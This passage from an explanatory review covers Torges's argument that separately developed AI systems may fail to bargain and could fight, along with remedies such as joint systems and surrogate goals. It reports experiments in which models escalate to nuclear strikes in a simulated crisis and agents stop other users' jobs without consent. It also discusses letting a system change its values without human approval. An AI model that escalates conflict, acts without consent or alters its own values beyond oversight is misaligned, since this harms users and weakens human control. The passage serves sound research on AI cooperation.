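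This argument shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but not that failure is likely. If every further round of talks had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five rounds would leave about a 3 percent chance of failure. Clifton suggests a similar approach, in which agents commit in advance to using a higher-level bargaining process if their first commitments clash. But the rounds may not be independent, because a system has a reason to hold out now if its rival is sure to compromise later.

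Torges also says that a system might reject an offer, even when rejection means war, because it has committed itself to refusing unfair offers. Such a commitment protects it, since rivals would exploit a system that accepted everything. The commitment could arise during training, come from imitating humans, or be a deliberate move in a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first.

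Clifton explains these races with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 each. A driver can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this at once, they crash. Agents that watch each other closely may notice such a move in time to respond, but being watched also makes the move more worthwhile.

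Torges says that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might prevent the systems from fighting only a limited war and then resuming negotiations. He adds that his example leaves out complications such as private information, which would make failure more likely. But it also leaves out mediators, partial deals and repeated talks, which could make failure less likely. His argument is therefore strongest for disputes in which a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible.

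Advanced AI systems might be reasonable enough to work out a rule they can all accept. Torges says only that training might not favor this kind of reasoning. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni gives a fuller reason for doubt, using the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that can make fully credible commitments and have overcome the problem of private information. Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's commitment before making his own. But Alice then has a reason to commit to demanding more from anyone who looks first, so Bob may prefer to commit without looking.

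Bob could also commit to lowering his demands whenever they clash with Alice's, but this too would give her a reason to demand more. Finally, the two might reason so similarly that each could treat their own choice as a sign of what the other will do. DiGiovanni doubts this would always work, because systems with the same theory of rational choice could still model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

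DiGiovanni concludes that it is confused to assume AI systems will bargain in equilibrium. Equilibrium would require each system to predict the other's strategy correctly, but each may have a reason to commit before learning it. This criticism also applies to the 52.5 percent calculated above and to parts of Torges's article, which uses equilibrium to define both of his problems. But it makes Torges's conclusion more plausible, because agents with wrong expectations can do even worse than 52.5 percent, as the total-maximizer and the equalizer did. DiGiovanni does not claim that failure is inevitable.

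Other work at CLR gives more reason for optimism. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarize a 2024 result that agents sufficiently transparent to each other plausibly have reasons of their own to adopt certain strategies. If all the agents adopt them, each is guaranteed at least the value of its least preferred agreement. In the concert game, even if the systems still disagreed about the concert, the first would get at least 3 and the second at least 2, rather than nothing.

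### Experiments with language models

Researchers can now test parts of this argument on language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, in 51,906 trials. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the total, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

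These differences support Torges's claim that separate development leads to different behavior. But in coordination games the models' scores were much closer, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so the large differences there are weak evidence about whether two cooperative systems would choose the same agreement.

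Language models have had mixed results in Bach or Stravinsky, also called Battle of the Sexes. In repeated play, the two sides can take turns getting their way, but *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 failed to alternate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 coordinated nearly perfectly by the end of repeated games, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

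Communication does not always help language models coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), it consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce coordination in Battle of the Sexes, which the researchers ran fewer times. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that models' strategic abilities vary and are easily influenced by extra information in the prompt. Some of these failures may therefore come from weak reasoning and disappear in better models, whereas Torges's argument is about disagreements that would remain between excellent reasoners.

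Fewer experiments have studied threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) built 101 scenarios in which a model must decide whether to give in to a threat. They describe cases such as someone threatening to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. As part of testing a remedy, the researchers wanted to know whether models would respond the same way to an equally costly but harmless threat. Because the threats are written into the scenarios, the experiment does not measure how often the beliefs of two AI systems would clash.

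*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a scenario closer to the Cuban Missile Crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

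| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation raised its already extreme choices to the highest level. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

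Some games also resembled the prior selection problem. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against the other models, but it won 75 percent of its games with a deadline. In one of these, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its announcements and reasonably predicted a conventional attack. But the approaching deadline had changed GPT-5.2's behavior, and GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign on that turn, which an accident turned into all-out war.

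Payne's simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, which left less room for compromise than a real crisis would. Each model also played only 14 times, counting the game against its own copy twice.

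## What AI developers could do to prevent conflict

In the second half of his article, Torges argues that developers are better placed than their AI systems to prevent conflict, because developers who agree now on how their systems will bargain can hardly tell whom the agreement will favor. The systems may later be able to work this out precisely, which would give them a reason to fight over the terms.

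### The advantage of not knowing

In the concert game, Stravinsky gives one party 5 and the other 2, while Bach gives each 3. Suppose two developers must choose between these arrangements before they know which position their system will be in. At even odds, each expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 from Stravinsky and 3 from Bach. Both want Stravinsky, so they only need to talk to each other. Torges thinks developers are closer to this situation than to the original dispute, because they are unsure of their own values, the rules they would prefer and what each arrangement would lead to. They can be much surer that avoiding a war is worth a lot.

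The developers do not need to be completely ignorant of who will get the better position. A developer that puts its chance of getting it at p has an expected payoff of 2 + 3p from Stravinsky, which is more than 3 if p is above one third. Two developers who put their chances at 60 and 40 percent would still agree on Stravinsky. At 80 and 20 percent, the weaker one would expect only 2.6 and would hold out for Bach.

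Torges adds that most people are loss-averse and pay little attention to scale, so they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a larger share of something enormous. He expects AI systems to have less of this bias. He also draws on the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators have a reason to explore together when they do not know the best possible deals, but turn to bargaining tactics when they do. Negotiators who do not know the best deals may settle for one that is worse for both sides than an available alternative. Torges accepts this drawback, though he notes that on some moral views the waste could be a tragedy.

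Developers may be losing this advantage. In Affonso's experiments, Anthropic's models made more generous offers than OpenAI's newest ones. A developer that expects its system to be the tougher bargainer has a reason to resist a rule of equal shares. Still, results from today's language models may be weak evidence of how their much more capable successors will bargain.

### Two developers in a toy model

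For the case where developers do know whom each arrangement favors, Torges imagines two who understand the problem, can solve it and can coordinate at no cost. They play the concert game, and the result depends on the order of their moves.

If one developer moves first and chooses Stravinsky, the other follows, because it gets 2 by following and nothing by refusing. If they move at the same time, the outcome is open unless one can credibly commit to a choice beforehand. In repeated play, an agreement is self-enforcing once reached, because neither developer gains by departing from it alone. But the developer that gets 2 from Stravinsky may insist on Bach. It loses 2 in a round of deadlock, but if its rival then gives way, it gains 1 in every later round and is ahead after three of them. The rival loses 5 in the deadlocked round, but it would lose 2 in every later round if it gave way, so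 it may hold out too.

A developer with a clear lead moves first. In a close race, both developers fix their designs before seeing the other's, so they effectively move at the same time. Successive releases resemble a repeated game. Torges considers coordination close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead. Conflict is also least likely in that case, because the leader might become too powerful for any rival to challenge.

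Successive releases could also help developers who have never heard of the problem. If two companies' early systems interact badly, engineers may adjust them until they cooperate, without understanding why the systems failed to do so before. Torges thinks this depends on how fast and how smoothly AI develops. Early failures would do less damage, which gives engineers time to learn but also makes holding out less risky.

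### Compatible systems or a joint system

Developers could keep building separate systems but make them compatible. Torges doubts that they could agree directly on priors or rules of fairness, because a trained network may contain these only implicitly. Developers could instead agree on what shapes these priors and rules, such as the rewards and environments used in training. They might also adopt common written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining, or give the people who train the systems the same instructions on which behavior to approve.

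The alternative is a joint system, built through a shared engineering project or a full merger. Torges prefers it because a single system has no rival to bargain with, the agreement is harder to abandon, and the developers stop racing each other. This works fully only if every relevant developer joins. If American companies merged and Chinese ones stayed out, the most dangerous dispute might remain, with fewer and stronger parties. The partners would also have to decide how the system should weigh their different goals, and pooling resources might speed up AI development. Torges therefore only leans toward thinking such a merger would be desirable, though more so in a close race.

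Torges is less sure that developers would choose a joint system, because of transaction costs, the effort and expense of making and keeping a deal. Whether developers build a joint system or only agree on compatible features, finding partners is easy, since they are few and know each other, but negotiating could be complicated. Once made, an agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, while two merged teams need a common administration. The transaction costs of a joint system also rise faster as more developers join. Torges knows of no case in which actors merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. They agree on standards instead. Joint projects such as Concorde and CERN had other motives, mainly sharing costs.

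He considers this only weak evidence, and the claim about enforcement is open to doubt. An agreement enforces itself if breaking it hurts the developer that breaks it. But a flexible system ends up following the rule of an inflexible one, so a developer could profit by secretly making its system less flexible. Rivals would then need inspections, and compatible systems would lose some of their cost advantage. Torges expects strong reasons for a joint system if there are only a few developers, all of them private, and they understand the astronomical stakes and care about them. He is more pessimistic about other cases, and thinks competing national projects may be far more reluctant to cooperate.

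### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a small-scale version of this choice by comparing one AI agent serving a whole group with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had no common goal and competed for a limited resource. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a computing budget too small for all of them. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the value of the best possible selection of jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they could not. Teams also did worse overall in the other three tasks.

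This counts in favor of a joint system, but many of the failures had little to do with rival ideas of fairness. Paliskara and colleagues report results for each model separately, not for teams that mix models from different developers, so the agents failed even without the mismatch that worries Torges. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. In another task, assistants often placed group orders before another user's request had reached them. Some behavior was closer to conflict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

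Common rules often removed the gap between teams of agents and a single agent. In a fully booked clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents met the needs of both the urgent patient and the patient who had to move 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3 percent. In a task where programmers competed to have their changes included in a software release, teams did better than a single agent once they knew the release manager's priorities.

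These rules resemble Torges's compatible features, and they show that separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent. But the release manager had already decided whose work mattered most. Rival developers have no one to make that decision for them, and their systems might be fighting over it.

### The danger of concentrated power

A joint system could also give too much power to the people who control it. Separate systems can check each other, but opponents of a single dominant system would have nothing comparable to resist it with. Several developers or governments could share control and each hold a veto, but this would add to the governance burden that already makes a joint system less attractive.

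One of Torges's proposals is to encourage mergers only in close races. His model is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people at most work. The promise might typically take effect when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise presents the clause as an alternative to racing. But the clause doesn't name anyone other than OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies, and it leaves the details to later agreements.

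The promise was still formally in place in 2026. The clause remained on OpenAI's website in June, and a table in *November update*, by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists it as surviving with the rest of the Charter. However, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, left it out of *Our principles*, his statement of the company's principles that April. He expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems, but also promised to resist the consolidation of power in the hands of a few.

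OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and proposed shared safety standards. This approach is closer to compatible systems than to a merger. OpenAI has a commercial interest in defending competition, but concentrated power is a real danger whatever the company's motives.

### Helping developers agree

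Torges's other proposals apply even if developers never merge. He wants to make developers aware of the problem in ways that machine learning researchers find convincing, such as tests that show where cooperation between AI systems fails. He also suggests forums such as the Partnership on AI or standards bodies, where a developer that concedes on one issue can gain on another. Researchers could propose an obvious compromise for developers to settle on, and agreements on easier subjects could build trust.

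*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to mediate or at least enable such cooperation. Torges had left open how far antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would allow his proposals. According to Yildirim, the companies' worries about this law made many people suspect ulterior motives. The companies' talks were a response to the pace of AI development, but similar talks could cover how AI systems bargain.

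For developers who remain unaware of the problem, Torges suggests shared training environments or tournaments in which different companies' systems meet before release. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones in isolation. Later developers would then adapt to the first system, but companies might race to be first so that they could set the terms. Tournaments would make agreement harder by showing developers which rules favor their own systems, so developers would do better to settle the main terms before they see the results.

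### Making failure less harmful

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are meant to reduce the damage when AI systems fail to agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, using the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that leave a dispute to their representatives. To limit the damage if the representatives go to war, the countries change the representatives' instructions in advance, in a way that helps both countries however the representatives bargain.

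One such change is a surrogate goal, a new goal that gives others something harmless to threaten. For example, a developer might make its system dislike the drawing of a certain meaningless pattern. In the earlier example, the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. Suppose the target gives in half the time, and the threatener gains 10 when it does and loses 8 by carrying out the threat when it doesn't. The threatener expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and the target expects to lose 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

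Now suppose the target gives in just as often to threats to draw the pattern, and the threatener loses only 7 by drawing it. The threatener expects to gain 1.5 from this threat, so it switches to it. By its original values, the target now expects to lose only 5, because a failed threat leads to nothing worse than a drawing. The two sides still disagree about when a threat is a bluff, but their disagreement does much less harm.

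The target has to take both threats equally seriously. If it gave in less often to the harmless one, the threatener might go back to the real one. DiGiovanni notes that a larger saving for the threatener could make up for some doubt about whether the target takes both equally seriously.

He also describes an SPI based on renegotiation. In his example, one AI system demands 50 percent of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Since the demands are incompatible, the device goes off. With renegotiation, both systems keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will struggle for control without the device. They could also simulate a war and honor the result.

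### Three obstacles

Agents may still refuse an SPI that would benefit them all. On its research page, the Center on Long-Term Risk summarizes a 2026 post on three reasons an agent might expect to do better by opting out.

The first is the incentive to make higher demands. Just as people with insurance may take more risks, an agent that no longer fears the doomsday device might demand 60 percent instead of 50. DiGiovanni considers a condition that requires an agent to make the same demands as if the other side had not taken part. But an agent could meet this condition and still demand more because it expected the other side to take part, so he is also studying a stricter condition.

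An agent might also opt out to signal aggressiveness, since others may concede more if refusing a safer way to fight makes it look more dangerous. DiGiovanni argues that an agent can deter harder bargaining by offering the safer outcome only to those who do not bargain harder against it. He acknowledges that this may fail if agents judge each other by crude signs, such as whether they use SPIs.

The remaining obstacle is choosing between SPIs, because different ones favor different parties and the original bargaining problem can return. The 2024 result that Macé and colleagues summarized partly solves this, but DiGiovanni says the theory behind it assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how the others would have acted in other circumstances. He also reports that one of its algorithms needs reworking because it makes an unconditional offer that others could exploit. Sauerberg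 and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies SPIs based on promises whose violation others can detect afterwards, which may be easier to check.

### What developers could do now

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that developers could accidentally rule them out. A developer might sensibly forbid its system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. He suggests letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot consult humans, and believes this exception would add very little risk. But the developer would have to trust the system to judge correctly when no humans are left to consult.

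CLR has started to present such proposals to people outside the organization. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), participants in a February workshop on what AI companies could do recommended more work on the basic concepts and on tests for unambiguously bad behavior. CLR has since run its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to continue them. CLR also plans a pitch to technical staff at AI companies, who may not know this branch of game theory. The pitch will ask only for measures that require little from the companies. CLR says that a lack of staff is slowing the work.

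Anthropic's fellows program funded *Worse Together*, a paper on conflict between AI agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by the company as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can readily escalate into a turf war. They recommend research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. A company could start such training on its own, whereas the compatible systems Torges describes would require rivals to agree. But if its competitors did not do the same, their systems could exploit its more considerate agents.
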